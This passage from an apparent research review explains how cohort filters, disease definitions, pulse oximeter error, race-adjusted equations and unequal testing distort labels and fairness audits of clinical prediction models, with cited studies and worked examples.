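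*Biases in Race and Ethnicity Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records* (Acitores Cortina, Fatapour and colleagues, 2025) applied 19 filters, one at a time, to four databases with about 12 million patients. At Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles, 16 of the 19 filters removed a significantly larger share of Black patients than of White patients. At Columbia in New York, 18 filters removed a larger share of American Indian and Alaska Native patients than of any other group. The pattern was weaker in All of Us, a national research programme that recruits under-represented groups.

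These counts of significant filters are a poor guide to the size of the differences, because with millions of patients even a tiny difference is significant. Race was unknown for 36% of the Cedars-Sinai patients and 60% of those at Columbia, and the filters removed the most data from this group. The comparison between Black and White patients covers only people with enough contact for someone to record their race. Some of the All of Us figures also look wrong. Only 1.8% of participants passed a filter that required one week of observation, probably because of how the database stores dates.

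Other studies disagree about the direction:

- **Children with asthma at one site:** Juhn and colleagues (2022), as summarised by Razzano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health*, found that 41% of children of lower socioeconomic status had missing records, compared with 24% of the others.
- **Young adults at NYU Langone in New York:** *Addressing Information Biases Within Electronic Health Record Data* classed 60% of 454,612 patients as having insufficient data, but 21.6% of them had Medicaid, almost the same as the 23.2% among patients with sufficient data.
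- **Community health centres:** in *Environmental, Social, and Health Burdens in relation to Sleep-Disordered Breathing*, the patients excluded for missing data were more often White, male and over 50.

The last study required data on patients' surroundings and social circumstances, and its centres serve mostly people with low incomes, so the different direction of its result is not surprising. A completeness rule does not always remove minority patients disproportionately, so an auditor has to count how many patients it removes from each group.

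Requiring earlier visits ensures that patients have the medical history a model uses. It also selects patients who are more likely to return to the same hospital, where the record will show the outcome. Among the four databases, requiring at least one outpatient visit kept 73% of patients at Cedars-Sinai and 41% at Columbia. Such a requirement may change outcome rates only slightly. In *The impact of race and ethnicity on outcomes in 19,584 adults hospitalized*, a study of COVID-19, mortality was 21% overall and 20% among patients with earlier data on other illnesses. But that comparison pools all groups, so opposite changes in different groups could cancel out.

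### Known demographics

Patients of unknown race, whom an auditor cannot place in a racial group, are often the sickest, as the Stanford death rates suggested. In Boston, Siddiqui and colleagues found that race was unknown for 22.7% of the patients who died and 11.5% of those who survived. Dropping the patients of unknown race would lower the cohort's death rate from 13.9% to 12.3%. The missing data are also hard to recover, since the researchers read 258 charts by hand and could identify race in only 14%.

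Auditors cannot calculate how excluding patients of unknown ethnicity changes each group's results, because they don't know which groups those patients belong to. The audit of mortality scores in eICU and MIMIC-III excluded 17% and 29% of admissions, respectively, because of unknown or other ethnicity, age limits or missing scores.

Pradhan and colleagues report that their inclusion criteria did not change the demographic distribution of their sample. From 73,140 stays in MIMIC-IV, they kept adults with sepsis and a first stay of at least a day, and excluded patients of unknown race. This left 15,601 patients, 10% of whom had limited English. However, their figures are hard to reconcile. In the text, 14.6% of patients are in a group without a specified race, which the criteria should have removed, and 68.8% are White, compared with 82.1% in the table.

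### Counting each group at every step

Medical papers usually include a participant flow diagram, which gives the number of patients left after each exclusion. Ellen, Matos and colleagues (2024), in *Participant Flow Diagrams for Health Equity in AI Research*, propose adding the make-up of the cohort at every step: age, sex, race or ethnicity, socioeconomic status and perhaps severity. They also propose a standardised mean difference for each change. For a group whose share goes from $p_1$ to $p_2$, it is

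$$\text{SMD} = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}}$$

Requiring a test result can change the racial makeup of a cohort. In one eICU example, Ellen and colleagues limited a sepsis cohort to patients with a result for troponin, a test for heart damage. This cut the cohort from 17,161 patients to 1,094 and raised the White share from 78.0% to 85.3%. By their counts, the rule kept 7.0% of White patients, 5.6% of Black patients and 1.7% of Hispanic patients. Differences between hospitals in who gets tested, or in which results reach the database, could explain some of this gap. In an example from MIMIC-IV, requiring a blood gas test lowered the Black share from 9.1% to 6.1%. The Equiflow package automatically draws flow diagrams that show how each exclusion changes the cohort's makeup. An absolute standardized mean difference above 0.1 may be a meaningful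 change.

The diagrams take little effort to make, and Acitores Cortina and colleagues likewise ask researchers to publish group sizes before and after filtering. But the 0.1 threshold is a poor guide for small groups. The Black share fell from 9.1% to 6.1%, so Black patients stayed in the cohort at two thirds of the average rate, yet the SMD for this change alone is only 0.11. When the first-stay rule dropped a third of publicly insured stays and a quarter of private ones, the SMD for insurance was 0.07.

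Composition can also stay nearly the same while error rates change. Suppose each group in the worked example has 1,000 patients and the 30-hour rule removes only the early deaths. Group 1's share of the cohort rises from 50.0% to 50.5%, an SMD of 0.01, although the rule eliminates a six-point gap in true positive rates. Death rates change more, from 10% in both groups to 9.1% in Group 1 and 7.2% in Group 2. A diagram that gave each group's outcome rate at each step would show the problem.

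### When strict criteria are justified

The best defence of a strict criterion is that it matches the model's intended use. A hospital that runs a model 24 hours after admission never scores the patients who die or go home before then, so an audit should leave them out. One way to test a criterion is to ask whether staff could apply it at the index time. At hour 24 they know that a patient is an adult and has been there for a day, but not whether the patient will still be there at hour 30 or will leave before day ten. If the criteria require a 30-hour stay, the audit omits a patient who dies at hour 27, even though the hospital would have scored that patient. The six-hour gap still makes sense for training. The audit could report results for the omitted patients in a separate row, and do the same for patients of unknown race, whom the hospital will also score.

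Strict criteria can also reduce label error. Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues (2011), in *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records*, compared a pneumonia cohort built from electronic records with a carefully checked reference. Errors in a minority of cases changed measured mortality substantially. A narrower cohort came closer to the reference, but they warn that a much narrower one may have other biases that are hard to estimate. *Constructing Epidemiologic Cohorts from Electronic Health Record Data* recommends excluding patients who lack minimum data and favours requiring primary care in the same health system, though it accepts that this selects less healthy people.

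The trade-off is harder to judge in a fairness audit, because label error and selection can distort the same metric, as they did in the invented readmission cohort. A rule that keeps only regular local patients could reduce missed readmissions and still distort the true positive rate because of the patients it leaves out.

Researchers can measure the trade-off in filtering patient records where claims data show what the hospital record missed. The Weber Lab's *Biases introduced by filtering electronic health records (EHRs)* describes a project that ran from 2020 to 2024 to do this. The project planned to split national claims by provider to imitate the gaps in hospital records, and then check which filters found the patients with the fewest gaps. It would then test on records from 57 institutions whether the filters improved a model that predicts hospital admission.

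## Disease labels built from codes, drugs and measurements

After choosing a cohort, an auditor has to decide which patients in it had the outcome. Dates are enough to label a readmission, but labeling diabetes or sepsis requires a phenotype definition, a rule for deciding from codes, drugs and test results whether a patient has the condition. Many cohorts, such as "adults with sepsis", also depend on such a rule.

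### Many rules for one disease

A definition of type 2 diabetes might require a diagnosis code, a prescription for a drug that lowers blood sugar, and a haemoglobin A1c test, which reflects average blood sugar over the past few months. Each requirement excludes some patients who have the disease. For example, a patient who manages diabetes by diet has no prescription, and one who was tested at another clinic has no A1c result in the data. Requiring only the code would include some people without diabetes, such as those whose doctor entered the code while ruling the disease out.

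Researchers often define the same disease in different ways. Wiley, Rasmussen and colleagues (2025), in *PhenoFit*, a framework for judging whether an existing definition suits a new study, cite reviews that found 66 definitions for asthma, 30 for heart failure and 17 for heart attack. Shoaibi, Ostropolets and colleagues (2024), in *Variation in Phenotype Definitions in Observational Clinical Research*, applied 49 published definitions of Alzheimer's disease, major depression and pulmonary arterial hypertension to six databases. Different definitions of the same condition produced distinct groups of patients and very different incidence rates.

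A disease definition can be narrower than its name suggests. Wiley and colleagues point to "heart failure" definitions that require an ejection fraction (the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat) below 40%. These definitions find only one subtype and miss patients whose hearts pump normally but fill poorly, a form more common in women than in men.

Published accuracy figures are of limited use, partly because they depend on the criteria reviewers use to judge cases. Definitions of heart attack had a positive predictive value of 94.6% under one set of clinical criteria and 65.3% under another. Most validation studies also measure only part of the error. Reviewers usually read the charts only of patients the definition selected, which gives the positive predictive value but doesn't show how many cases the definition missed. Of 33 validation studies of heart attack definitions in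 one review, all reported positive predictive value but only 11 reported sensitivity, the share of true cases that a definition finds. Accuracy figures for separate patient groups are even rarer.

### Eight definitions on one hospital's records

Sun, Bhave and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Phenotype Definitions for Algorithmic Fairness*, audited disease definitions as if they were prediction models. They applied five published definitions of Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut, and three of type 2 diabetes to records from NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital. They then compared women with men and Black patients with white patients on each definition's estimated prevalence (the share of patients it includes), sensitivity, and precision (positive predictive value).

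Disease labels built from codes, drugs and measurements may be biased in three ways. Doctors may diagnose a disease later in groups whose symptoms differ from the textbook. They may treat some groups less, so a definition that requires a prescription misses more of their cases. Some patients get most of their care in emergency departments, so a definition that requires a clinic visit may miss them.

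The Crohn's definitions produced cohorts of very different sizes. The last column gives Black patients as a share of the Black and white patients in each cohort.

| Definition | Main requirement | Women | Men | Black share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ananthakrishnan | Any of four diagnosis codes | 6,809 | 6,124 | 12% |
| HERA | Any Crohn's code, with no earlier history of the disease | 4,085 | 3,222 | 13% |
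| Thirumurthi | Code from an inpatient or emergency visit, age 18 or over | 1,670 | 1,587 | 20% |
| Benchimol | Five Crohn's diagnoses in four years, with no earlier history | 1,129 | 1,025 | 13% |
| Stepaniuk | Code from an inpatient or emergency visit | 532 | 543 | 17% |

The two definitions that require an inpatient or emergency visit produced the cohorts with the highest shares of Black patients. They were also more sensitive for men and Black patients, while HERA and Benchimol, which accept outpatient visits, were generally more sensitive for women and white patients. Sun and colleagues conclude that men and Black patients at this hospital more often receive Crohn's care in an emergency or during an admission. Earlier research similarly found that Black children with Crohn's disease made more repeat visits to emergency departments.

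The comparison by race covers about half of the patients, because 39% to 55% of each cohort are in another group or have no recorded race. The smallest cohort has 101 Black patients, so its estimates are rough.

The Miller definition of diabetes matched about 126,000 patients, LEGEND about 132,000 and PheKB only 6,155. All three require a diabetes drug, but only Miller counts insulin as one. Miller's sensitivity was about equal across groups, while LEGEND was more sensitive for women and Black patients, and PheKB for men and white patients. Sun and colleagues suggest that leaving out insulin may explain these gaps, and recommend including it when a study aims to cover everyone with the disease. Insulin can only be part of the explanation, because LEGEND and PheKB both leave it out but have gaps in opposite directions.

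### When the majority is wrong

Sun and colleagues had no chart review to supply the true diagnoses needed to calculate sensitivity and precision. They instead used a silver standard, which counts a patient as having Crohn's disease if at least three of the five definitions include them.

A vote like this cannot detect an error that most of the definitions share. All five Crohn's definitions need a diagnosis code, so a patient whom no doctor has diagnosed gets no votes and counts as healthy. Sun and colleagues cite research that Black patients with Crohn's disease are often underdiagnosed and that the true prevalence is about the same in Black and white people, yet all five definitions gave a higher prevalence among white patients. Suppose that 100 people in each group have the disease, that doctors have diagnosed 90 of the white patients and 60 of the Black patients, and that a definition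 identifies 80% of those diagnosed. Measured against diagnosed patients, its sensitivity is 80% for both groups. Measured against everyone with the disease, its sensitivity is 72% for white patients and 48% for Black patients.

The voting rule also introduces bias. A patient who sees only outpatient doctors and has fewer than five recorded Crohn's diagnoses can meet at most two definitions, HERA and Ananthakrishnan. To count as a case, the patient needs a third vote, which has to come from a definition that requires an inpatient or emergency visit or from the one that requires five diagnoses. The silver standard therefore classifies patients with mild, well-managed disease as not having Crohn's. If Sun and colleagues are right about who gets outpatient care, this removes more white patients and women from the "true" cases, and those patients then count as false positives for HERA and Ananthakrishnan.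 Sun and colleagues did find that both definitions were more precise for Black patients, and that HERA was more precise for men. They attribute the result for men to women's longer history of related diagnoses, but the voting rule could produce the same pattern.

The rule also limits the scores. Every patient it counts as a true case must belong to at least one of the three smaller cohorts, which together contain at most 6,486 patients. Ananthakrishnan's cohort has 12,933 patients, so its precision could not exceed about 50% even if all of them had Crohn's disease. In the diabetes comparison, PheKB is too small to change much, so the "majority" is roughly the patients whom both Miller and LEGEND include.

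None of this casts doubt on the study's main finding, since the cohort counts alone show that the choice of definition changes who is in the group. The sensitivity and precision figures are better read as measures of agreement between definitions. Chart review on a random sample would be a stronger standard, although it would still miss patients whose disease was never recorded in the chart.

When a definition supplies the outcome in an audit, its sensitivity carries over into the model's results. Suppose a definition finds a share $s_a$ of the true cases in group $a$, whatever the model's score, and includes nobody by mistake. The model's true positive rate is then correct, but

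$$\text{PPV}_a^{\text{measured}} = s_a \times \text{PPV}_a^{\text{true}}$$

and calibration shifts in the same way. Among patients with a true risk of 20%, an auditor would see the disease in 18% of a group where the definition finds 90% of cases, and in 12% of a group where it finds 60%. If the missed cases also tend to have low scores, the measured true positive rate rises too, as in the invented readmission cohort.

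### A sepsis label, step by step

Some labels, such as sepsis, come mainly from measurements. Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection. The current criteria, from *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016), require a suspected infection and a rise of at least two points in the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score, which gives zero to four points to each of six organ systems.

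Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis*, computed the label for intensive care patients as follows:

1. Find the time at which staff first suspected an infection. Researchers usually infer this from orders. For example, Alrawashdeh, Klompas and Rhee (2023), in *The Impact of Common Variations in SOFA Score Calculations on Sepsis Surveillance*, required a culture and at least three days of antibiotics.
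2. Take the period from 48 hours before that time to 24 hours after it.
3. Compute the SOFA score for every hour. If a measurement is missing, use the last earlier value, and if there is none, give that organ zero points.
4. Subtract the lowest score so far in the period, assuming a starting score of zero for patients with no known organ problems. If the difference reaches two, the patient has sepsis.

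Older sepsis criteria work differently from newer ones and select different patients. *Disparities in Social Determinants among Performances of Mortality Prediction with Machine Learning* (2021) compared six sets of criteria and found that the share of patients each set identified differed by race, insurance, marital status and language.

The lungs can supply both points on their own. The original SOFA score uses the ratio of PaO2, the oxygen pressure in arterial blood, to FiO2, the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes (0.21 for room air). Measuring PaO2 takes a blood sample from an artery. Many patients never have one, but nearly all have a pulse oximeter, a clip that shines light through a finger and estimates the oxygen saturation of the blood. This estimate is called SpO2. SOFA-2, the update released in October 2025, accepts SpO2 when there is no arterial sample. Nasa, Battaglini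 and colleagues (2026), in *PaO2/FiO2 and SpO2/FiO2 ratios revisited*, give the cut-offs:

| Points | SOFA, PaO2/FiO2 | SOFA-2, PaO2/FiO2 | SOFA-2, SpO2/FiO2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 or more | Over 300 | Over 300 |
| 1 | Under 400 | 300 or less | 300 or less |
| 2 | Under 300 | 225 or less | 250 or less |
| 3 | Under 200 | 150 or less | 200 or less |
| 4 | Under 100 | 75 or less | 120 or less |

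Three or four points generally also require breathing support.

### What the pulse oximeter gets wrong

The best-known evidence of racial bias in oximeters is a letter by Sjoding and colleagues (2020), *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*. They compared oximeter readings with arterial blood samples from patients receiving extra oxygen. HealthDay (2021) reported that one cohort, from the University of Michigan, had 10,789 pairs of measurements from 1,333 white and 276 Black patients, and the other, from several hospitals, had 37,308 pairs. They counted how often the oximeter showed a reassuring 92% to 96% while the arterial saturation was below 88%. According to a summary by the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness (2020), this happened in 12% of measurements for Black patients and 4% for white patients in Michigan, and in 17% and 6% in the other cohort.

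Later studies found smaller ratios. Among patients with COVID-19 at 186 hospitals, *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry* found the same error at least once in 18.3% of Black, 20.9% of Hispanic and 13.0% of white patients. In *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements*, Wong, Charpignon and colleagues (2021) used the first arterial sample from 87,971 hospital encounters. They defined hidden hypoxemia as an arterial saturation below 88% with an oximeter reading of 88% or more, and found it in 6.8% of Black and 4.9% of white patients. These studies count different things, so their figures are not directly comparable. All of them use recorded race as a rough substitute for skin colour.

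Pulse oximeters have a small average error. *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (2022) found that they overstated oxygen saturation by 1.71 percentage points across all patients and by 2.60 points for Black patients. The racial gap widened at lower readings, the ones that add points to the SOFA score.

### How the error reaches the label

A small oximeter error can change whether a patient near a cut-off is labelled as having sepsis. Suppose two patients with an infection have a true arterial saturation of 88%, breathe 36% oxygen and have no arterial sample on record. If the oximeter overstates the first patient's saturation by 1.71 points, it reads 89.7%, the ratio of saturation to inspired oxygen is 249, and SOFA-2 gives two points. If it overstates the second patient's saturation by 2.60 points, it reads 90.6%, the ratio is 252, and SOFA-2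 gives one point. With no other organ affected, only the first patient has sepsis in the database. I chose these numbers to sit at the boundary, and most patients are not there, but individual errors are often much larger than the average.

The original SOFA score does not use the oximeter, but the oximeter's error can still affect it. Staff who see a reassuring reading have less reason to take an arterial sample. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Prognostic Accuracy of SpO2-based Respiratory Sequential Organ Failure Assessment*, say the conventional method is to treat a missing PaO2 as normal, which gives the patient no points for the lungs. Wong and colleagues found arterial samples in 5.6% of white patients' encounters and 2.8% of Black patients', although part of that gap may come from pooling intensive care data with data from whole hospitals.

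Researchers who use the original score often substitute SpO2 when arterial samples are missing. At five Massachusetts hospitals, Alrawashdeh and colleagues found a sepsis incidence of 14.2% with arterial samples alone and 19.7% with this substitution, so more than a quarter of the labels under the broader method depend on an oximeter reading. Mortality among patients labelled with sepsis fell from 10.1% to 7.8%, which implies that only about 2% of the added patients died. Many of them may have been only mildly ill, so the broader method is not clearly more accurate.

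SOFA-2 formally allows the SpO2 substitution. Among 74,615 patients with suspected infection, Zhu and colleagues found that the original score and SOFA-2 gave the same sepsis label to 89.6%. Only SOFA-2 labelled 6.8% as having sepsis, and only the original score labelled 3.5%. The respiratory component was among the main reasons for the new labels. In the two American databases, about half of the patients labelled only by SOFA-2 met the criteria for using SpO2.

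Nasa and colleagues warn that oximeter error can inflate the SpO2 ratio in patients with darker skin, but neither they nor Zhu and colleagues count the sepsis labels that each racial group loses. Wong and colleagues come closest to measuring the error's effect on SOFA. At the first arterial sample, Black patients with hidden hypoxemia had a slightly lower total SOFA score than other Black patients (4.98 versus 5.26), but more of them died in hospital (20.6% versus 14.7%). All of these patients had an arterial sample, so their scores could reflect the low oxygen. Patients without an arterial sample are the most likely to lose a label, and their records contain nothing that would reveal the error. An auditor could estimate the loss in patients who have both measurements by computing the label once with PaO2 and once with SpO2 and comparing the results by group.

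The damage to an audit is worse when the model also uses the same oximeter readings as input. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) showed in *Bias in vital signs* that these readings differ by race. Models that used oximeter saturation, heart rate and breathing rate distinguished Black from white intensive care patients with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.60 when arterial saturation replaced oximeter saturation.

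Suppose 100 Black patients have sepsis and a model flags 60 of them. Ten of the 100 are not labeled as having sepsis because the oximeter read too high. The same readings lowered their risk scores, so the model flagged only two of the ten. The auditor counts 58 flagged patients out of 90, a true positive rate of 64% instead of 60%. The labeling error hides eight of the model's 40 misses and makes the model look better for the group for which the oximeter is least accurate.

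### Equations that include race

The formulas used to define some diseases have included race. Laboratories estimate kidney function from creatinine, age and sex, and a widely used equation from 2009 multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients. This raised an estimate of 55 to 64, and chronic kidney disease is usually diagnosed below 60. A revised equation has since dropped the race term, so a Black patient can now be diagnosed from a blood test result that the old equation would have put above the cut-off.

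*What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026) analyses a similar change for lung function. A spirometer measures FEV1, the volume of air a person can blow out in one second. Reference equations predict the healthy value from age, sex and height. A result below the lower limit of normal, usually the 5th percentile of healthy people, counts as abnormal. The GLI-2012 equations made separate predictions for four racial groups. Their replacement, GLI-Global, gives the four groups equal weight in a single equation, and the American and European respiratory societies now recommend it for everyone.

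Whether a lower average FEV1 among Black people is healthy or a result of pollution, hazardous work and other harmful exposures is disputed. Adibi and Sadatsafavi show that the single equation implies an answer. For a person of given age, sex and height, they compute

$$\phi = \frac{L_{\text{Global}} - L_{\text{Black}}}{L_{\text{White}} - L_{\text{Black}}}$$

where each $L$ is the healthy FEV1 that an equation predicts. If $\phi = 0$, the equation treats the whole gap between Black and white people as normal, and if $\phi = 1$, it treats all of it as the result of exposure. With data from a national health survey, they estimated $\phi$ at 62% for Black adults. Their own earlier study attributed only 26% of the gap to social determinants of health, though such estimates can only include the exposures that a survey measures.

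Suppose the old equations predict 3.5 litres for a white patient and 3.0 litres for a Black patient of the same age, sex and height, while GLI-Global predicts about 3.3 litres for both. If the lower limit is roughly 80% of the prediction, switching to GLI-Global raises the Black patient's limit from 2.4 to 2.65 litres and lowers the white patient's from 2.8 to 2.65 litres. The switch changes the label from healthy to ill for a Black patient who exhales 2.5 litres, and from ill to healthy for a white patient who exhales 2.7 litres.

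The choice of equation therefore affects which fairness criterion the label can satisfy. Scores from the race-specific equations have about the same distribution in every group, as demographic parity requires. Scores from the race-averaged equation differ between groups, but studies of mortality and symptoms suggest that patients with the same score have about the same risk whatever their race, as sufficiency requires.

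Predictive accuracy cannot show which equation is right. Adibi and Sadatsafavi tested a deliberately bad equation that predicted the same healthy FEV1 for everyone, regardless of age, sex or height. Its scores predicted ten-year mortality with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.64 for GLI-Global and 0.60 for GLI-2012, probably because uncorrected FEV1 also reflects age. If an auditor's records span the change of equation, the auditor should at least recompute every label from the raw volumes with the same equation. Otherwise, a patient's diagnosis can depend on the year of the test.

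## Outcomes known only for patients who were tested

Many outcomes are known only for patients who had a particular test, such as spirometry. Researchers still need an outcome value for untested patients, and they usually enter "no disease".

### How an untested patient becomes a negative

Consider a model that predicts serious infection. A doctor who suspects an infection orders a blood culture. If bacteria grow, the patient gets a positive label, and if nothing grows, a negative one. A patient whose doctor suspected nothing has no culture, and gets the same negative label as the patient with a clean result. The Sepsis-3 label works like this too, because it usually starts from an order for cultures. With $T = 1$ for tested patients, and an accurate test,

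$$Y = T \times Y^*$$

Researchers label untested patients as negative partly because a model trained only on tested patients may apply only to the small fraction of patients whom doctors test, as Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) explain in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*. The negative label is also often right, since doctors mostly skip tests for people who look well. Labeling untested patients this way becomes a problem for an audit when the share of missed cases differs between groups.

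Chang and colleagues use "disparate censorship" for any difference in testing rates between groups, and "undertesting" for such a difference among patients at equal risk. Auditors should worry about undertesting when researchers also count the untested patients as healthy.

### Fewer tests or less disease

Suppose 20% of Group 1 and 10% of Group 2 have a positive label. Group 2 may have half as much disease, or it may have the same amount but doctors test only half of its cases. The labels would be the same either way. The testing rate does not show which explanation is true, because doctors ought to test a healthier group less.

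The share of tests that come back positive is a better clue. If Group 2 gets fewer tests and a larger share of them are positive, doctors are probably waiting for stronger signs of illness before they test. But this share is an average, and a group with many obvious cases will have a high share even if doctors apply the same standard to everybody. Chang and colleagues suggest threshold tests, statistical models that estimate the level of risk at which doctors start testing each group.

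### What missing tests do to the error rates

Let $q_a$ be the share of true cases in group $a$ whom doctors test, and assume for now that testing does not depend on the model's flag. Let $m_a$ be the share of patients with a negative label who really have the disease. With $\pi_a$ for the true outcome rate,

$$m_a = \frac{(1-q_a)\,\pi_a}{1-q_a\pi_a}$$

As with a disease definition that misses cases at random, the measured true positive rate stays correct and the positive predictive value shrinks by the factor $q_a$. The false positive rate changes too:

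$$\text{FPR}_a^{\text{measured}} = (1-m_a)\,\text{FPR}_a + m_a\,\text{TPR}_a$$

It rises because the model is good at flagging sick people, and some sick people now count as healthy.

In a hypothetical example, two groups each have 1,000 patients, including 200 true cases. The model has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both. Doctors test every case in Group 1 and a random half of the cases in Group 2.

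| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive label, flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Positive label, not flagged | 40 | 20 |
| Negative label, flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Negative label, not flagged | 720 | 740 |
| Apparent true positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| Apparent false positive rate | 10% | 17.8% |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 67% | 33% |

Of the 160 apparent false alarms in Group 2, 80 are sick patients whom nobody tested. The model therefore looks as if it over-flags this group, with nearly twice the false positive rate and half the positive predictive value. It also looks miscalibrated, because patients with a true risk of 20% appear to have a risk of 10%. The flag's measured AUROC falls from 0.85 to 0.81.

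Acting on this result would hurt Group 2. To bring the group's apparent false positive rate back to 10%, the hospital would have to cut the flags among its patients with a negative label from 160 to 90. A higher threshold would do that partly by no longer flagging some people who have the disease. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) makes the general point that a model can satisfy a fairness constraint on faulty labels and violate it on the correct ones.

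### When doctors test the patients who look sickest

Doctors decide whom to test based on symptoms and vital signs. The model often uses the same information, so the cases it flags are more likely to get a test. As with selective entry to a cohort, the measured true positive rate equals the true rate multiplied by the share of flagged cases that doctors test and divided by the share of all cases that they test.

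The table shows Group 2 again, with the same model and the same 200 cases, under different testing habits.

| Which Group 2 cases doctors test | True positive rate | False positive rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 80% | 10% | 67% |
| Half, at random | 80% | 17.8% | 33% |
| 60% of flagged cases, 10% of the others | 96% | 16% | 40% |
| 45% of flagged cases, 70% of the others | 72% | 18.7% | 30% |
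| Flagged cases only | 100% | 9.5% | 67% |

In the third row, doctors and the model miss the same people, so the model seems to catch almost everyone in the group that doctors test least. In the fourth row, the model catches unusual cases that doctors miss, but these detections don't count as correct.

The situation in the last row can arise once a hospital uses the model to decide whom to test. Only flagged patients can then have a positive label, so the apparent true positive rate is 100% in every group, however many cases the model misses. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove a version of this in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, which mostly concerns decisions such as loans, where a lender sees whether people repay only if they get a loan. The equal opportunity gap is always zero if an auditor computes it only among people whose outcome the decision revealed.

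### When unequal testing makes the model itself worse

So far the model has performed equally well for both groups, and only the audit has been wrong. But developers also train models on these labels, and Chang and colleagues used a simulation to study the effects. They simulated two groups of patients with ten features each. A patient had the disease if a risk score reached 5. Doctors tested everyone whose score was above a threshold and only a few patients below it. The researchers raised this threshold from 5 to 7 for one group at a time. They trained one model on true disease status and another on labels that counted untested patients as healthy, then evaluated both against true disease status.

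If the groups have the same features and the same link between features and disease, unequal testing creates no gap in AUROC, because the model cannot tell the groups apart. (An audit that used the recorded labels would still show a gap in false positive rates.)

If one group has riskier features, the AUROC gap between groups depends on which group doctors undertest. The gap widened steadily as doctors missed more cases in the high-risk group. When they missed cases in the low-risk group instead, the gap was at most 0.01, because that group had few cases to miss.

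If the same features indicate different risks in each group, as heart attack symptoms do in women and men, a gap appears between the groups when doctors don't prioritize patients for testing in order of true risk. The gap grew as the doctors' order moved further from the order of true risk.

The simulated features separated sick from healthy patients perfectly, which real features never do, so the sizes of these gaps mean little. Their directions are more useful, and they show that a low testing rate is most damaging in a group with a lot of disease.

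### Testing gaps in two emergency departments

Chang and colleagues also compared testing in MIMIC-IV across 337,630 admissions of White patients and 80,293 of Black patients. Black patients were significantly less likely to have a blood count, metabolic panel, blood culture, chest X-ray, arterial blood gas or BNP (a test for heart failure). The comparison did not adjust for how ill the patients were, and the researchers say it does not prove undertesting.

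A later University of Michigan study, *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024), did adjust. It used 541,310 emergency visits at Michigan Medicine and 336,824 at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The researchers matched visits by Black patients one-to-one with visits by White patients of the same age and sex who had the same main complaint and triage score (the nurse's rating of urgency on arrival). Excluding unmatched visits left 141,510 in Michigan and 94,320 in Boston.

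| Test | White minus Black, Boston | White minus Black, Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 1.7 points | 2.0 points |
| Metabolic panel | 1.5 points | 1.9 points |
| Blood culture | 0.9 points | 0.7 points |
| Troponin | −2.1 points | −2.2 points |

Matching removed most of the raw difference, which had been 9.1 points for blood counts in Boston. For troponin, the gap reversed, and Black patients had more tests. In the same database, an infection label could therefore be less complete for Black patients while a heart attack label is less complete for White patients.

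The remaining gaps are small. Boston staff took blood cultures in 10.3% of the matched visits by White patients and 9.5% of those by Black patients, a ratio of 0.92. If every infected White patient had a culture and 92% of infected Black patients did, a positive predictive value that was really 67% in both groups would appear as 67% for White patients and 61% for Black patients. This distortion is much smaller than in the invented example, in which doctors missed half of the cases. But the real shortfall among infected patients could be larger or smaller, since the study's testing rates cover all patients, infected or not.

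The study has other limitations. The matched cohort in Boston kept only 51% of Black patients' visits and 19% of White patients' visits. Triage scores may be biased, although dropping them from the matching gave similar results. After matching in Boston, White patients were still 2.7 percentage points more likely to be admitted, and admitted patients have more tests. The data also cannot show whether doctors tested Black patients too little or White patients too much.

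### How often staff take a measurement

Even patients who get the same test can get it a different number of times. In *Implicit Bias in Critical Care Data*, Shi, Hubbard and colleagues (2024) counted vital signs and laboratory tests in the first 24 hours of intensive care for 23,426 patients in MIMIC-III, adjusting for severity of illness and other demographic variables.

| Average count in 24 hours | White | Black | Hispanic |
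|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 34.2 | 32.8 | 32.4 |
| Heart rate | 31.1 | 30.1 | 29.6 |
| Haematocrit (share of blood made up of red cells) | 2.75 | 2.49 | 2.48 |

Age made a larger difference. Patients over 65 had 12.2 temperature readings and those aged 18 to 30 had 9.7, while the number of laboratory tests fell with age. The study covers only patients with an arterial line, a tube in an artery for continuous monitoring, so it misses any inequality in who gets one.

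A label such as "haematocrit fell below the limit" is positive if any reading is low, so taking more readings makes a positive label more likely. If a patient's haematocrit is below the limit a fifth of the time and each reading is an independent draw, the chance of catching a low one is 46% with 2.75 readings and 43% with 2.49. Missing one or two blood pressure readings out of more than 30 matters less.

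Measurement counts also help predict the outcome. Shi and colleagues predicted death in intensive care within the next 12 hours with an AUROC of 0.85 from patients' characteristics and measured values, and 0.76 from the counts alone. A model can therefore learn how worried the staff were. If staff worry less about one group at the same level of illness, the model's scores for that group will be too low.

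Not every study finds less testing of minority patients. Pradhan and colleagues studied testing for lactate, a blood marker that helps diagnose septic shock, in their MIMIC-IV sepsis cohort. After adjustment, Black patients had slightly higher odds than White patients of being tested on the first day (odds ratio 1.19), and Asian and Hispanic patients had about the same odds as White patients. Women had 6% fewer repeat tests than men, and privately insured patients had 7% more than others. But all of these patients already had a sepsis label, so the study leaves out patients whose infection nobody suspected.

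### Using only the tested patients

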